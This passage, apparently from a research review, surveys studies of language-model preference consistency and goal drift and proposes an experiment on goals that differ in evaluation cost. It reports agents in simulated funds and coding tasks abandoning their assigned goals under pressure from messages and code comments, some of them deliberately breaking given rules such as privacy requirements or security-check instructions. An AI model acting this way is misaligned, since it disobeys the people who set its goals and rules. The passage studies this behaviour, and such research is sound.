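A single small dip counts as a failure on this test, but a model passes if it rejects the outcome every time, however good it gets. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed 80.1 per cent of the comparisons, but its choices showed a statistically detectable trend in only 58 per cent. At least 22 per cent of the comparisons therefore passed without a detectable trend. Reasoning made such trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from ignoring the differences between versions of the outcome rather than ranking them better.

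In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer a different explanation of cycles. In seven open models, they found more cycles than random noise around any single ranking could produce. A mixture of several consistent rankings often fitted the models' answers better. For example, a model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Such a model would have several consistent rankings but no consistent overall ranking. However, a mixture was also needed to explain several models' answers about which of two American cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so the mixtures needn't come from conflicting values.

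Ordered choices may also have little to do with wanting anything. *Do LLMs have desires* argues that goals motivate effort, and that a choice between two options can't reveal this motivation. It suggests telling a model that doing well at a task will bring about an outcome, then checking whether it does better when the outcome is one it supposedly prefers. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using the models' preferences and found no reliable effect. A good fit to a utility function is therefore weak evidence that a model has a final goal.

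### Keeping to a goal over a long task

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Simulated employees and investors then sent messages arguing for the other goal. If a model put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2.

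When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions almost eliminated the drift. Models did worse when they had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to cutting emissions and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did this almost perfectly after 64 steps, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, which caused much less drift. When they replaced the model's own earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of responses replaced. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than forgetting an instruction far back in the text, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

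*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated fund and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many models continued in the wrong direction when they took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Models that reasoned before acting usually resisted better than those that didn't.

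Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions halfway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when it reasoned, but kept pursuing profit when it didn't. They leave open whether the model missed the change or ignored it when it didn't reason. Consistent behaviour may therefore sometimes be a sign of too little reasoning.

Drift remains a problem for longer tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) trains a second model to detect and correct drift, and notes that drift builds up through actions that each look plausible. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, among the newest models in the preference studies, are older than the leading models of December 2026, and the models in the drift experiments are older still. Since drift in the 30-step test largely disappeared within a year, the exact figures are probably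 a poor guide to current models.

The findings about preferences and drift are compatible, because giving consistent answers to short questions is much easier than acting consistently over a long task. Rare lapses add up over many steps, just as rare errors do over many revisions of a goal. If a model copies its own earlier behaviour, one lapse makes the next more likely. An agent on a long task also has to find the options that a short question would supply.

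### Failing at a goal or giving it up

Some of what these studies count as drift is a failure to carry out a goal. In the tests where models had to switch goals, several named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they already held. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included existing shares, GPT-5-mini began to follow its goal perfectly, so it had probably misunderstood the instruction. In Arike and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked at the end. This looks more like a change of goal, although a model that copies its earlier actions may also copy the goal they imply.

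In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued for breaking it. In some runs the rule was to anonymise users' data, and in others it was to leave the data unchanged. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always kept the privacy rule but often broke the opposite one under this pressure. In another test, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run, and a second model that read the transcripts judged these violations to be deliberate. It found no intention behind some violations that occurred without any pressure, so those may have been mistakes.

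Following either privacy rule meant setting the same option to true or false, so neither took noticeably more computation, but agents did not follow both rules for equally long. The most likely cause is training, which often teaches models to protect private data. The third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, broke the privacy rule under pressure instead, which would be surprising if privacy were an easier goal to keep. Goals can therefore differ in durability for reasons unrelated to how much thinking they require.

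Giving the same model more time to think can help separate the effects of training from those of limited thought. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56 to 90 per cent for outcomes about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent for religion. A lack of thinking time might explain much of the model's failure on life and species, but hardly any of its failure on religion. The researchers suspect that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. More time can even make the effects of training worse, as when models reason at length about a trivial question because it resembles a famous paradox.

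Defenders of strong orthogonality can accept all these findings, because none of the studies compares goals that differ only in how much computation they need. The studies also don't test Christiano's suspicion, since the goals in the drift experiments were all fairly easy to check. Camara's trilemma doesn't explain the cycles, because a choice between two options is far too small for it to apply.

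### An experiment with matched goals

A direct test would train copies of one small model on goals that differ only in separability or in how long a plan takes to score. Each problem could offer 30 projects to accept or reject, with a table of 465 positive and negative numbers, one for each project and one for each of the 435 pairs. Under the inseparable goal, a pair's number counts only if both projects go ahead. Under the separable goal, it counts whenever one particular project of the pair goes ahead. Scoring a given plan then requires the same information and about the same time under either goal, but the model can judge each project independently only under the separable one. The experimenters could find the best possible score by checking all of the roughly one billion plans.

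To vary how much computation evaluation takes, researchers could give two other groups of models the separable goal and a tool that scores plans. Each use of the tool would take 10 units of computation from one group's budget and 1,000 from the other's. Every model would also receive an imperfect indicator of a plan's value, such as the number of projects in the plan, without using any of its computation budget.

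Training would start with six projects and a generous budget, and continue until all the groups did equally well even when the indicator was misleading. This would make it less likely that some models had learned to follow the indicator from the start. The models would then move on to 30 projects and a tight budget. They would also choose which of their own plans to train on next, because Christiano's doubt is about agents that supervise their own retraining.

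After many rounds, the experimenters would return each model to the six-project problems with free evaluation and plenty of time. A model that went back to its original goal would only have been planning badly, whereas one that still followed the indicator, despite evidence that this lowered its score, would have changed its goal, at least as far as its behaviour shows.

Comparing models given equal computation would test the weakened claim. A fair test of strong orthogonality must also compare them at equal performance, with extra computation for the models whose goal is harder to achieve.

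| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Goals differ in performance but not in drift | Only the part of the weakened claim about how well agents pursue goals |
| Drift differs at equal budgets but not at equal performance | The weakened claim, though defenders of strong orthogonality could blame the goal's own difficulty |
| Drift differs even at equal performance | Christiano's suspicion, if the goals that are costlier to evaluate drift more, and the case against strong orthogonality |

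Another group of models could test the payment argument. They would learn to earn points and then be given a client who awards points according to the same table. If they matched the models trained directly on the goal, pursuing that goal for its own sake would have no added disadvantage in this setting.

If 10 per cent of the models with one goal drifted and 20 per cent of those with the other, the experiment would need about 200 separately trained models per goal to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The experimenters should also run a version that keeps the scoring rule in a file that retraining can't alter. If the difference in drift disappeared in that version, defenders could say that a better design solves the problem, and the disadvantage would apply only to agents that store their goals in the network they retrain.
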